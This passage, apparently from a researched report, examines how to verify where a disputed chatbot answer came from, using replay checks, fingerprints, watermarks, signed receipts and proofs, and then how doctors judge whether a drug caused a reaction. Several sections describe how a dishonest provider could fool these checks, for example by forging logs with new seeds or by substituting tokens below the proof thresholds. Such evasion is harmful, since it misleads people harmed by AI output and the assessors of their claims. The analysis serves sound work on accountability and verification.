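3. The checker gives a trusted copy of the model the same context and the claimed answer, regenerates the random numbers from the seed, and works out which token should have won at each position. This takes only one pass through the model because the checker already has the whole text.
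4. If the claimed token is the winner, it scores zero. Otherwise its score is the gap between the two totals, up to a fixed maximum.
5. The checker averages the scores and compares the average with a threshold. Honest runs on different chips and settings determine the threshold, so that ordinary rounding differences don't count as cheating.

If $\ell$ is a token's logit, $g$ its random number, $T$ the temperature, $\hat t$ the token that should have won and $t^*$ the claimed token, the score before the cap is

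$$\left(\ell_{\hat t}+T g_{\hat t}\right)-\left(\ell_{t^*}+T g_{t^*}\right)$$

In this invented example, a person reports that a chatbot answered "Use sodium bromide". The temperature is 1, and each word is one token.

| Claimed word | Its total | Best other word | Its total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5 | Try | 1.8 + 0.1 = 1.9 | 0 |
| sodium | 3.0 + 0.2 = 3.2 | potassium | 2.1 + 0.7 = 2.8 | 0 |
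| bromide | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | sulfate | 3.0 + 1.1 = 4.1 | 3.2 |

The average score is about 1.07. With this seed, the model should have written "sulfate", so someone may have changed the last word. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, about six tokens in 10,000 either scored above 2 or were words the checker's copy had ruled out as too improbable. A mismatch on "bromide" is therefore strong evidence of a change, provided the assessor singled out that word beforehand. An honest 300-token answer has about a one in six chance of containing such a mismatch somewhere.

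Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 2,000 everyday prompts. When the provider was honest, over 98 percent of tokens usually matched exactly. Even with the wrong seed, 76 to 85 percent matched, because many tokens are nearly certain whatever the random numbers are. In a 300-token answer, an assessor should expect about six mismatches if the seed is right and 45 to 72 if it is wrong.

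The wrong-seed test comes closest to the case of a forger who pastes in real text from another session. The researchers measured success by AUC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen bad sample as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, the AUC for a wrong seed was 0.87 with 10 tokens and 0.9999 with 100. Token-DiFR also detected 4-bit quantization, a way of storing the weights less precisely to save money, with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens. It was much worse at detecting a temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1, with an AUC of only 0.77 on Qwen3-30B-A3B even with 10,000 tokens.

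The team tested Token-DiFR on misconfigured providers, not on disputed incident reports. In its controlled experiments, the checker always had the true context and the expected seed. In a dispute, a bad score could mean that someone forged the answer, that the assessor has the wrong version of the model, or that the context is missing a stored memory.

A provider that has the seed will usually have the answer too, so Token-DiFR is mainly useful for checking the provider's log. If the provider rewrote a logged answer, the new text would probably not match the old seed, and a court-appointed expert with access to the weights could discover the change. But a dishonest provider could rerun the request with new seeds until it got a harmless answer, then log that answer with the seed that produced it. This false record would pass the expert's check. To rule this out, the provider would have to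 commit to the seed or the answer before the dispute, for example in a signed receipt.

Related methods try to make the comparison exact. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, regenerate randomly chosen segments of an answer, which can expose an altered passage in otherwise genuine text. If two of 20 segments are altered, a checker who samples five has about a 45 percent chance of finding one. Sampling saves money when there are many answers to check, but a checker with a single disputed answer should regenerate all of it, which took only 32 seconds for their 792-token example. The method requires identical hardware and software, which may be hard to find a year later.

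*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) imitates every rounding step in software, so the check doesn't require the same chips the provider used. If the provider reports a few extra details of the computation with each answer, the check gives a pass or fail result.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations at every token. A provider can save a compressed version of these, called a fingerprint, with each answer. Someone with the model's weights can later run the same context and answer through the model and compare the new activations with the fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues found that their version, Activation-DiFR, which doesn't need the sampling seed, could detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens.

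Activation fingerprints show that a text could have passed through the model, but not that the model generated it. A model computes activations for any text, including text that a person typed. A dishonest provider could replace a harmful answer with a harmless one, run the harmless one through the model, and save a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues describe such a fingerprint as proof of "reconstructability" rather than proof that the model generated the text. When they changed only the random seed and allowed a false alarm rate of at most 1 percent, their fingerprinting method, Activation-DiFR, detected the change hardly better than guessing would.

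*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes another trace, found in the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. The last stages of nearly every modern model scale its internal numbers onto a high-dimensional sphere, then stretch and rotate the sphere into an ellipse. Each model has its own ellipse, so the full set of probabilities for a single token can identify the source. In tests with four open models, the true source was always the closest match by several orders of magnitude. The method also distinguished two versions of the same model saved at different points in training.

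This signature would be very hard for an outsider to forge, because working out a large model's ellipse from its answers takes an impractical amount of computation. But a screenshot or an exported chat contains only words, without the probabilities needed to check the signature. The method could help if a developer's app had saved those probabilities, but it would identify the model without showing what the user asked.

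### Tests that identify a service

Other tests compare many outputs and don't need the suspect model's weights. In model equality testing, an investigator sends the same prompts to a service and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that Gao and colleagues used this method on 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 gave answers incompatible with Meta's original weights.

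Bruckner's own test, from July 2026, uses one-word answers. He asked 165 models, in four languages, for things like a random number from 1 to 100, a favorite color or the result of a coin flip. Models are bad at answering randomly, and their biases differ. Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47 and Llama 3.3 favored 53, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Bruckner repeated most requests 30 times per model and compared the resulting distributions. The whole survey cost less than $35.

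At the threshold where both kinds of error were equally common, the test wrongly rejected 7.3 percent of genuine models and accepted the same share of impostors. The claimed model is therefore about 13 times as likely to pass the full test as another model chosen at random. With about 120 requests, the error rate was 10.6 percent. Bruckner left out models that always reason before they answer, and he warns that fingerprints drift as companies update their models.

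This kind of test could help when a person used an app advertised as running a well-known model. Bruckner could not distinguish the answers of Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, from those of an open Qwen model. He presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation. In an incident report, such a result would raise doubts about which model produced the reported output.

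But the test identifies the service as it runs on the day of the test, not the source of one past answer. It might also miss the cause of an incident. Testing Grok after xAI removed the faulty instruction in July 2025, for example, could have correctly identified the model without revealing the instruction. Canonne and colleagues did start from existing texts, but they needed about 2,000 samples of code to distinguish well between models, and a disputed report usually contains one answer.

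Style can reveal more about a single text if it is long enough. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites research on 32,000 AI-written programs as evidence that models leave detectable signatures in their writing. Bruckner cites a study in which Sun and colleagues correctly identified, 97 percent of the time, which of five models had written a full chat response. If the errors were spread evenly, the method would be about 130 times more likely to name ChatGPT when ChatGPT wrote the response than when a particular one of the other four did. This comparison leaves out human forgers, and it can't expose someone who had ChatGPT write the fake.

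### Watermarks

A provider can make its text easier to recognize by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. The software uses a secret key and the preceding text to select a set of favored next tokens, then makes them slightly more likely to appear. A detector with the same key counts how many favored tokens a text contains.

Every illustrates this with a paragraph that has eight places where another word would do. The watermarked version matches the key in seven of them, and an ordinary version matches in four. If each place in unmarked text has a 50 percent chance of matching, seven or more of the eight would match by chance about 3.5 percent of the time. For 70 or more matches out of 80, the chance is about one in 600 billion. Short answers are therefore poor evidence, and so are factual answers that leave little choice of words.

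Text watermarks have become much more common because of the EU's AI Act. According to Every, Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, and Anthropic is marking text from new Claude models worldwide because it can't reliably limit the change to Europe. *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026) explains that Claude's system is based on Google's. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to marking output from models launched in the EU from August 2, 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that providers had until December 2 to make older models comply.

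In October, OpenAI announced that it would watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU and let developers elsewhere opt in (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). The EU's voluntary code of practice requires watermarks only for free-form text of more than 200 tokens, according to the law firm Freshfields. The policy institute CEPA notes that California's AI Transparency Act does not cover text.

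OpenAI has published error rates. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that its detector catches about 80 percent of 200-token passages when the company aims for 1 percent false positives. After someone changes a quarter of the words, it catches only 17 percent. These figures translate into the following likelihood ratios:

| Text | Ratio if the detector finds the mark | Ratio if it doesn't |
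|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unchanged | 80 | 0.20 |
| 200 tokens, a quarter of the words changed | 17 | 0.84 |

If a system was definitely watermarking its text at the time, a missing watermark in an exact copy is fairly strong evidence against a report. The bromism patient used ChatGPT long before OpenAI's announcement, and he had only his memory of the answer. A person's paraphrase won't preserve the watermark. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted by United Nations University, Claude's mark may not survive in text that someone has "heavily edited, paraphrased, translated, or mixed into other writing". The Next Web (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had published no figures for false positives or false negatives.

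A positive result may show that the text fits a provider's key, but not who received it or what they had asked. The reckless doctor's lines, for example, would carry a genuine mark. A forger might also learn enough about the pattern to imitate it. A study for the European Commission (2026) includes the difficulty of imitating a watermark among its criteria for judging them. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), researchers will get access to the company's detector first, so most people with a complaint won't be able to run the check themselves.

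### Searching the provider's stored outputs

A provider can search its logs for the reported text instead of using statistical methods. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) calls this approach retrieval and notes that researchers at Google DeepMind treat it as separate from watermarks and other kinds of detection. If the provider finds a match, it can read the rest of the log entry, including the context.

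The provider can search for an exact phrase or for answers with a similar meaning. An exact search for a long, unusual sentence will rarely return a false match, but it will miss paraphrases. A search by meaning can find paraphrases, but it will also return other people's conversations about the same subject. If such a search wrongly matches one answer in 10 million, searching 30 days of ChatGPT's answers, at 2.5 billion messages a day, would return about 7,500 false matches. Searching one account with 2,000 answers would almost never return any. Starting with the user's account therefore makes sense, and it also protects other people's privacy.

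These error rates are invented, and providers do not appear to have published real ones for this method. They may not have to publish them, since Freshfields says the EU's code of practice treats internal logging as optional.

How much an empty search counts against a report depends mostly on whether the provider would still have the record. If a search finds 95 percent of the answers that remain in the log, and the log is known to be complete, the likelihood ratio of an empty result is 0.05. If there is only a 60 percent chance that the provider kept the answer, the ratio rises to 0.43. A provider that reports finding nothing should therefore disclose what it had deleted before the search.

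### What each method needs

None of these methods can show that the words contributed to the harm. They support the other links in the claim to different degrees:

| Method | Weights | Seed | Context | Provider's cooperation | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token likelihood | Yes, or many samples from the live model | No | Yes | Usually, for closed models | Origin, and the context to some extent |
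| Token-DiFR | Yes | Yes, unless the temperature was zero | Yes | Yes, for closed models | Origin and context, if nobody replaced the record |
| Activation fingerprints | Yes | No | Yes | Must have saved the fingerprint | That the text could have passed through the model |
| Ellipse signature | Final layer only | No | No | Yes, for closed models; the record must include probabilities | Which model computed the probabilities |
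| Tests of many outputs | No, but a trusted reference service or copy | No | No | No | Which model a service runs now |
| Watermark | No | No | No | Must have marked the text and must provide a detector | Which provider's system wrote the text |
| Search of stored outputs | No | No | No | Yes | Genuine record, origin and context |

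## Could every answer carry proof of its origin?

In May 2023 the Harvard Library Innovation Lab proposed adding a "Download" button to chatbots such as ChatGPT. A user who pressed it would get a file containing the answer and a statement of where it came from. OpenAI would sign the file, so nobody could alter it unnoticed. The statement could give the model, the time and the prompt. It could also record whether a safeguard had been triggered and whether the exchange was part of a longer conversation.

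The bromism patient's doctors could have learned from a file like this whether he had asked about food. But he probably wouldn't have had one, because people seldom save proof of an answer they don't yet know is dangerous, so proof is much more useful if it comes with every answer automatically.

The lab thought the main obstacle was probably the lack of a suitable file format for text. C2PA, an industry standard for attaching signed origin data to media, then worked mainly for images, video and audio. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) reports that the standard can now store this data in plain text as invisible characters. According to the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a program that implements the method, the characters survive copying and pasting. However, the standard reserves the method for cases where nothing else is feasible.

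### Signatures and hash chains

A digital signature uses two keys. The provider signs with a secret key and publishes a second key. Anyone can use the published key to check a signature, but unlike the shared key in TLS, it can't be used to make one. In practice, the provider signs a hash of the text instead of the text.

A signature on one answer doesn't protect the messages before it. A hash chain does, because each hash includes the previous one. In an invented conversation, a user writes that he wants to clean a hot tub ($q_1$), and the chatbot offers to help ($a_1$). He then asks what can replace chloride ($q_2$), and it suggests sodium bromide ($a_2$). If $H$ is the hash function, the provider computes two hashes and signs the second:

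$$h_1=H(0,q_1,a_1),\qquad h_2=H(h_1,q_2,a_2),\qquad s=\mathrm{Sign}(h_2)$$

Suppose $h_1$ begins with 4f9a and $h_2$ with c27e. If the user later changes "clean a hot tub" to "change my diet", $h_1$ might begin with 81d3 instead. $h_2$ then changes too and no longer matches the signature. Deleting the first exchange has the same effect. The user can still keep that exchange private by handing over $h_1$ in its place. The signature is then valid, but an assessor can see that something came before the question about chloride and can ask what it was.

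### AEX: binding an answer to its request

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, applies these methods to the interfaces through which software sends requests to a model. When an answer arrives in one piece, the system works roughly as follows:

1. The user's software asks for a signed answer and can include a random number.
2. The issuer, usually the provider, puts the request into a standard form, so that differences in spacing don't matter, and hashes it together with the random number.
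3. The issuer hashes the complete answer.
4. It signs a record containing both hashes and returns this with the answer.
5. A checker recomputes both hashes from the saved request and answer, then verifies the signature with the issuer's public key.

Many services send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. AEX links the pieces in a hash chain that starts from the hash of the request, so a checker can detect a missing, added or reordered piece.

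The user's software can leave parts of the request out of the hash, since companies that relay requests often add harmless fields such as tracking numbers. An assessor should insist on a hash of the full request. Otherwise a user could in principle leave out the field that holds the messages and present a genuine signed answer with an invented question.

AEX can also record changes that a trusted company makes after the model answers. If an app's filter rewrites an answer, the provider signs a hash of the original, and the app's company signs a receipt that links the original to the final version. The user can tell that the answer changed, but not what the filter removed.

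An AEX signature shows that the issuer vouched for this answer to this request. Guan notes that it doesn't show whether the answer is true or which weights produced it, and it doesn't rule out a hidden prompt or private document search. A dishonest issuer can sign anything, so the issuer's identity matters a lot. In an audit Guan cites, Zhang and colleagues found 17 unofficial services, all claiming to offer official models, in 187 research papers. About 46 percent of the services they tested failed a check of the model's identity. A signature from one of these services would show only what that service had returned.

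For reports of harm, being unable to verify the hidden prompt is probably a bigger problem than being unable to verify the weights. Signed copies of Grok's antisemitic posts from July 2025 would have proved that xAI's system wrote them, but not that an outdated instruction was the cause. A provider could also sign a hash of its hidden prompt, mixed with a random number so that nobody could guess the prompt. The hash would reveal nothing to outsiders, but if a court later ordered xAI to produce the prompt, the court could check it against the hash.

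Guan tested AEX on a single computer with a simulated model. Checking a simple answer took about half a millisecond, so the cryptography itself is unlikely to stop a provider from adopting AEX.

### Verifiable Conversation Transcript: signing the whole account

In June 2026 Xing and colleagues proposed Verifiable Conversation Transcript, or VCT, which covers every conversation in a user's account. It starts with a hash chain like the one above. Each link contains a question, its answer, the model's name and settings, details of any uploaded files, and the time. If the user regenerates an answer or edits an earlier question, the chain splits and the old branch stays in the record.

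The server then uses a Merkle tree to combine the final hashes of all the branches into one hash, the conversation root. It hashes the values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one remains. It combines the conversation roots in the same way into an account root. After each change, the user's device checks the new account root, and both the device and the server sign it. Proving that one conversation belongs to an account with 1,000 conversations takes only about ten hashes, so the user doesn't have to reveal the other 999.

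This structure helps when a user is accused of eliciting the output. If the user regenerated an answer 100 times, the conversation root covers all 100 branches. The user can't leave out 99 of them and claim to show the whole conversation, because the recomputed root would not match.

When the user deletes a conversation, the server replaces its root with a hash of the old root, the time of deletion and a label. The server can then erase the text, but the record still shows that the conversation existed and when the user deleted it. Someone who kept a full copy could still prove it was genuine.

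To share selected exchanges, the server first proves to the user's device that they belong to the signed account. It then places them in a new chain, and both sides sign the last hash. A recipient can check the package without contacting the server, even if the user has since deleted the original. But the new chain has no link to the exchanges the user didn't select, so a user could share a dangerous answer without the earlier message in which they asked for it, and the package would pass every check. An assessor should therefore ask for the complete conversation and proof that it belongs to the account root.

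Users would also need to save their own copies of conversations, because the device normally stores only the latest account root and its signatures, while the server holds the text. If the provider loses the text or refuses to supply it, the user has a valid signature but no conversation to check against it.

VCT adds little data, roughly 200 bytes per exchange, and the amount hardly depends on the length of the text. In a test account of 20 conversations, with about 21 KB of text (several thousand words) per exchange, it increased storage by 0.9 percent. With tiny placeholder messages, the increase was about 299 percent. A more ordinary 2 KB exchange would need about 10 percent more storage. Adding an exchange took about 9 milliseconds on a laptop. Xing and colleagues left out network delays and did not test how the records would grow over years of use.

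### Trusted hardware

Neither AEX nor VCT establishes what happened inside the provider's computers. Trusted hardware addresses part of this problem. A trusted chip runs a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip hashes the program and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An outsider who knows the hash of the approved program can then check that this program was running.

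That check doesn't link the program to a particular answer. Guan suggests combining the two methods by having the protected program sign the answers. The provider's staff then couldn't secretly produce a signed answer any other way unless they found a flaw in the chip.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that trusted hardware requires particular chips, and that people must trust the chipmaker's keys and software and the chip's resistance to attacks that read secrets from side effects such as timing. Song cites measurements on an Nvidia H100 in which protection slowed the chip by 2.9 percent when it handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4 percent when it handled one. A busy provider could probably tolerate the smaller slowdown. The chipmaker is also more neutral than the company accused of harm, though it may depend on that company as a customer.

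### FlashProve-Next: proving which model answered

Zero-knowledge proofs can replace trust in a chip with mathematics, but at a far higher cost. Song's system, published in November 2026, lets a provider prove facts about an answer without revealing its weights, hidden prompts or hidden reasoning:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for drawing tokens.
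2. The model answers as usual while software records intermediate results.
3. The provider commits to this record, and random numbers determine which pieces of the calculation and which token choices to check.
4. The provider proves that those pieces follow from the published commitment, within an allowance for rounding.
5. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer, using the commitment, the request and the answer.

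A valid proof shows that the provider has a record of a calculation that leads from the request to the answer and mostly follows the rules it committed to. Because the commitment includes the hidden prompts, the provider can't secretly swap them. In a test on a small model, the checker accepted the honest proof and rejected 13 kinds of cheating, including a changed hidden prompt and an altered reply.

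The small model, Qwen3-0.6B, took 5.5 seconds to answer. Proving that answer took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long, including 450 seconds on a graphics chip. Checking the proof took about 11 seconds. For a 4-billion-parameter model, Song ran only a reduced version with 6 samples instead of 153. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. But such systems prove a version of the model that uses simplified arithmetic, which can give different answers from the model people use.

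At these costs, Song suggests proving at most about 1 percent of answers. Someone who received a harmful answer would then almost never have a proof of its origin, unless the provider had kept the records needed to make one on request.

The system also lets a lot of cheating through. If a fraction $\sigma$ of the calculation is wrong, the chance that $k$ random checks all miss it is $(1-\sigma)^k$, as with a run of failed replays.

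The default thresholds are 50 percent for both the calculation and the tokens. The version that anyone can check without an outside party supplying the random numbers uses 105 samples for each of three groups. The chance of missing a calculation that is half wrong is then 0.5 to the power of 105, so the overall chance stays negligible even if the provider retries an enormous number of times. Song offers no guarantee below the thresholds, so a provider could substitute just under half of the tokens in every answer and still have its proofs accepted.

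Song set these thresholds to catch providers that secretly run a cheaper model, a substitution that affects most of the calculation. But a harmful answer may depend on one word. Lowering the thresholds to 10 percent would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much work and would still allow up to 29 substituted tokens in a 300-token answer, and changing "sulfate" to "bromide" takes only a few.

### Whom each design protects

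Song dismisses signed receipts as statements "by the party whose cheating we want to detect". That is a good objection if the customer suspects the provider of running a cheaper model. It is much weaker in a dispute over harm, because the user wants a record that the provider can't deny, and a provider has no reason to sign a dangerous answer it never gave.

| Design | User against a provider's denial | Provider against a user's forgery | Main gap |
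|---|---|---|---|
| Signed download | Strong, but only for answers the user thought to save | Weak, since most genuine reports would lack one | Whatever the signed statement omits |
| AEX | Strong, if the user keeps the request, answer and signature | Strong, if the service signs every answer | Hidden prompts, weights and other attempts |
| VCT | Strong, if the user keeps the text and proofs | Strong, if the assessor sees the whole conversation | Hidden prompts and weights |
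| Trusted hardware | Little, unless the protected program signs answers | Little, unless the protected program signs answers | Flaws in the chip |
| FlashProve-Next | Strong, for the few answers with a proof | Weak, since most genuine answers would lack one | Small changes to the text |

A provider benefits only if signatures are common enough that a missing one counts as evidence against a report. Suppose a service signs every answer and 80 percent of honest users can produce the signature when asked, while forgers never can. A missing signature then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, which is fairly strong evidence against the report. If users get a signature only by pressing a Download button, and 2 percent of them press it, the ratio is 0.98 and a missing signature is almost no evidence.

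Signed answers would also provide the advance commitment that Token-DiFR needs to expose a falsified log. Unlike a witnessed web session, a signature would work even if nobody had expected a harmful output.

None of these designs protects a user who has lost the record and remembers only the gist.

### Why providers don't sign their answers

No large provider appears to sign its text answers in a form that outsiders can check. In March 2026, the blog post *Sign your outputs* (meawoppl, 2026) said that no major lab offered this. That August, *AIRP Provenance Seal and Register* (Flores, 2026) still described models' responses as arriving as "unattributed text", and *AI Attestation Receipts* (Chueayen, 2026) proposed a compact signed receipt that people could check offline. Both August documents are individual drafts, not adopted internet standards.

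Some customers want signatures. In *Feature request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asks how to prove to a third party what OpenAI's interface returned. OpenAI may have stored the response, but only the project that requested it can retrieve it. The developer would have accepted a public link to the stored response, like the links ChatGPT users can share. That would be the easiest improvement to make, but the proof would last only as long as OpenAI kept the page.

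meawoppl argues that the obstacle is economic. A lab earns money each time someone asks a question. If it signed its analysis of a contract, the customer could pass the analysis to a hundred other people, who would no longer need to pay the lab for their own. This may be a real concern for business documents, but hardly anyone would want a stranger's signed advice about salt.

Liability is probably a stronger reason for providers not to sign answers. Providers already have their own logs, so a signature mainly gives the user evidence that only the provider had before. A company facing lawsuits over its chatbot's advice has little reason to volunteer that evidence. But signatures could also have helped Google in May 2024. If every AI Overview had carried one, The New York Times could have asked for it before reporting the fake answer about the Golden Gate Bridge.

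meawoppl expects labs to compromise eventually by signing only some products, letting signatures expire, or confirming the model without the full input. The last two would make signatures much less useful to people who have been harmed. The bromism patient used bromide for three months before he reached a hospital, and the main uncertainty in his case was what he had typed.

### Privacy and deniability

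Someone whose chat leaks today can say that it is fake. A signature removes that defense, so a blackmailer could do more harm with a signed conversation than with a screenshot. Some secure messaging systems are designed so that people can deny what they wrote, which is the opposite of VCT's aim.

The loss is smaller if only the provider signs. Its signature shows that its system gave this answer to this request, but not who typed the request. VCT's second signature ties the conversation to the user's own key. This protects users from a provider that invents messages in their name, which matters when prosecutors rely on chats, but it also makes genuine messages much harder to disown. The provider's signature is most of what is needed to verify a report of harm, so the user's could be optional.

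Hashes can leak information too. A person who sees only the hash of a short question can hash thousands of likely questions until one matches. Guan recommends adding random numbers to requests to prevent this. The Harvard lab also warned that the origin data might reveal too much about what users had submitted.

### Keeping the keys safe

Anyone who steals a provider's secret key can sign invented answers. A participant in the forum thread pointed out that OpenAI's models run on thousands of servers, some of them outside the company, which gives many people a chance to steal the key. The developer replied that a separate, tightly guarded service could sign the answers instead. That seems right, although signing would then take longer to build than the "afternoon of engineering work" that meawoppl estimates.

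If a signing key is stolen, the provider has to withdraw it, and people may then doubt even the genuine answers signed with it. A dated public record would help. The Harvard lab suggested a "hashes common", a shared database to which providers would send a fingerprint and creation date for everything they generate. If an answer's fingerprint was recorded before the theft, the thief could not have forged that answer with the stolen key. Providers would also have to keep old public keys available for many years, since lawsuits can start long after a conversation.

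Users also have keys to look after. In VCT, a user's key comes from a password and a secret stored on a trusted device. Xing and colleagues leave the recovery of stolen keys to other work. If the user dies, relatives who don't have both the password and the secret may be unable to sign a new package of shared messages. They would have to rely on the account root the user had already signed, and on the provider for the text.

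## How do doctors judge whether a drug caused a reaction?

A signature that proves what a chatbot wrote can't show that the words harmed anyone. Doctors have worked for decades on the similar problem of deciding whether a drug caused a particular patient's illness. *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (Varallo, Planeta and colleagues, 2017) includes the case of a 30-year-old man with viral meningitis who developed a rash in a Brazilian hospital while taking three drugs. Any of the three could have caused it, and viral infections can cause rashes too.

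*A Bayesian Approach to Causality Assessment* (Lane, Hutchinson and colleagues, 1986) defines a drug as the cause of an event if, without the drug, the event would not have happened as and when it did. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the drug, and Lane and colleagues add that there are "no good tests for drug causation". Assessors therefore combine weaker evidence, such as the timing and the other possible causes, and they have never agreed on one method for doing so. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) reports that a 2008 review identified 34 methods.

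### Stopping the drug and giving it again

If a reaction fades after the patient stops taking the drug, doctors call this a positive dechallenge. If it returns when the patient takes the drug again, they call it a positive rechallenge. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* ranks a positive rechallenge among the strongest evidence in drug safety. A positive dechallenge is weaker evidence, because some illnesses come and go on their own.

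Dechallenge can also mislead when a patient stops several drugs at once. *Correlation versus Causation?* examines 226 reports of liver and bile problems in people who took the painkiller flupirtine. In 32 of these reports, the patient improved after stopping flupirtine, but the report contained no information about other drugs. People in pain often take more than one painkiller, and these patients may have stopped them all.

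Rechallenge is stronger evidence because a coincidence would have to happen twice. Suppose a drug that caused a reaction would bring it back 80 percent of the time, while the same symptoms would return by chance 4 percent of the time. A positive rechallenge then has a likelihood ratio of 20. But doctors rarely have a rechallenge result. The outcome was known in only 14 of the 226 flupirtine cases, mostly because patients had taken the drug again without medical supervision. The problem returned or worsened in 13 of the 14. *Suspected cutaneous adverse drug reactions reported with traditional medicines* found that skin reactions faded after withdrawal in 52.1 percent of reports and recurred after the patient resumed the medicine in 0.3 percent.

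The main reason not to restart a suspected drug to see whether the reaction returns, which is called a rechallenge, is that it can hurt the patient. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* (2026) describes doctors who restarted a diabetes drug they suspected of causing depression with passive suicidal thoughts. They had the patient's written consent, checked on the patient weekly, and stopped the drug when the symptoms returned. They still concluded that the test had probably been avoidable, since a different drug later worked well.

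### The Naranjo scale

A causality scale is a fixed set of questions or categories for grading how likely a drug is to have caused a reaction. *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) introduced one of the most widely used scales. The assessor answers ten questions with "yes", "no" or "do not know". An answer of "do not know" always scores zero, and the assessor adds up the points from all ten questions.

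The last column of this table gives the scores for an invented patient. She starts taking enalapril, a blood pressure drug well known for causing a dry cough, and two weeks later she develops one. Her doctor hears the cough, rules out infection, asthma and other causes, and stops the drug. The cough fades, and she doesn't take enalapril again.

| Question | Yes | No | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
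| 2. Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| 5. Could other causes alone have produced it? | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in blood or other fluids? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
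| 8. Did a higher dose make it worse, or a lower dose make it milder? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Total** | | | **7** |

A score of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The patient's 7 points make enalapril the probable cause. If she later took it by mistake and the cough came back, she would have 9 points, enough for "definite". If the doctor had instead found a chest infection that could explain the cough, she would lose a point on question 5 instead of gaining two, and her total would drop to 4, or "possible".

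LiverTox (2012), a US government reference on liver injury caused by drugs, reproduces the full instructions. Question 1 requires at least two detailed published reports or an entry in a reliable source, such as a textbook. An assessor may answer "yes" to question 4 without a rechallenge if the link is already well known and giving the drug again would be unsafe or unethical. This seems like a mistake because it awards two points for a test that nobody performed and counts the earlier reports twice.

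Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011) object in *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* that nobody has justified the Naranjo scale's weights or cut-offs. They also found that some questions didn't fit their patients, which led to many "unknown" answers and lowered the scores. For example, some children had a fever and a low white cell count after every round of chemotherapy. All the investigators considered the drugs the definite cause, but the scores fell short of the 9 points needed for "definite".

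### The WHO-UMC categories

The other common method has no points. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), which works with the World Health Organization on drug safety, developed it with the countries in the WHO's drug monitoring program. The assessor considers the whole case and chooses one of six categories, which Manjhi, Singh and Kumar (2024), in *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*, set out as follows:

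| Category | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; disease or other drugs cannot explain the event; plausible response to withdrawal; a specific, recognized kind of event; satisfactory rechallenge, if necessary |
| Probable or likely | Reasonable timing; disease or other drugs are unlikely causes; reasonable response to withdrawal; no rechallenge required |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but disease or other drugs could also explain the event; information on withdrawal may be missing or unclear |
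| Unlikely | Improbable timing; disease or other drugs provide plausible explanations |
| Conditional or unclassified | The assessor needs more data or is still examining them |
| Unassessable or unclassifiable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supplement or verify it |

The last two categories fix a weakness of the Naranjo scale. An assessor who answers "do not know" to all ten questions gets a total of zero, which means "doubtful". A report with no information therefore gets the same label as one with good evidence that the drug was not the cause. Under the WHO-UMC system, the first report would be "unassessable" and the second "unlikely".

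Previous knowledge of the reaction also matters less in the WHO-UMC system, according to *Adverse drug reaction and causality assessment scales* (Zaki, 2011). That helps with a new drug, which has no history of reports.

### The Liverpool decision path

Gallagher and colleagues replaced the Naranjo points with a flowchart. In outline, an assessor works through it like this:

1. Check whether the event followed the drug. If it didn't, the drug is usually an unlikely cause.
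2. Check whether the patient improved after stopping the drug. The assessor can continue if this is impossible to judge, as with a single vaccine dose, or if the event caused lasting damage.
3. Judge how probable it is that an underlying disease caused the event.
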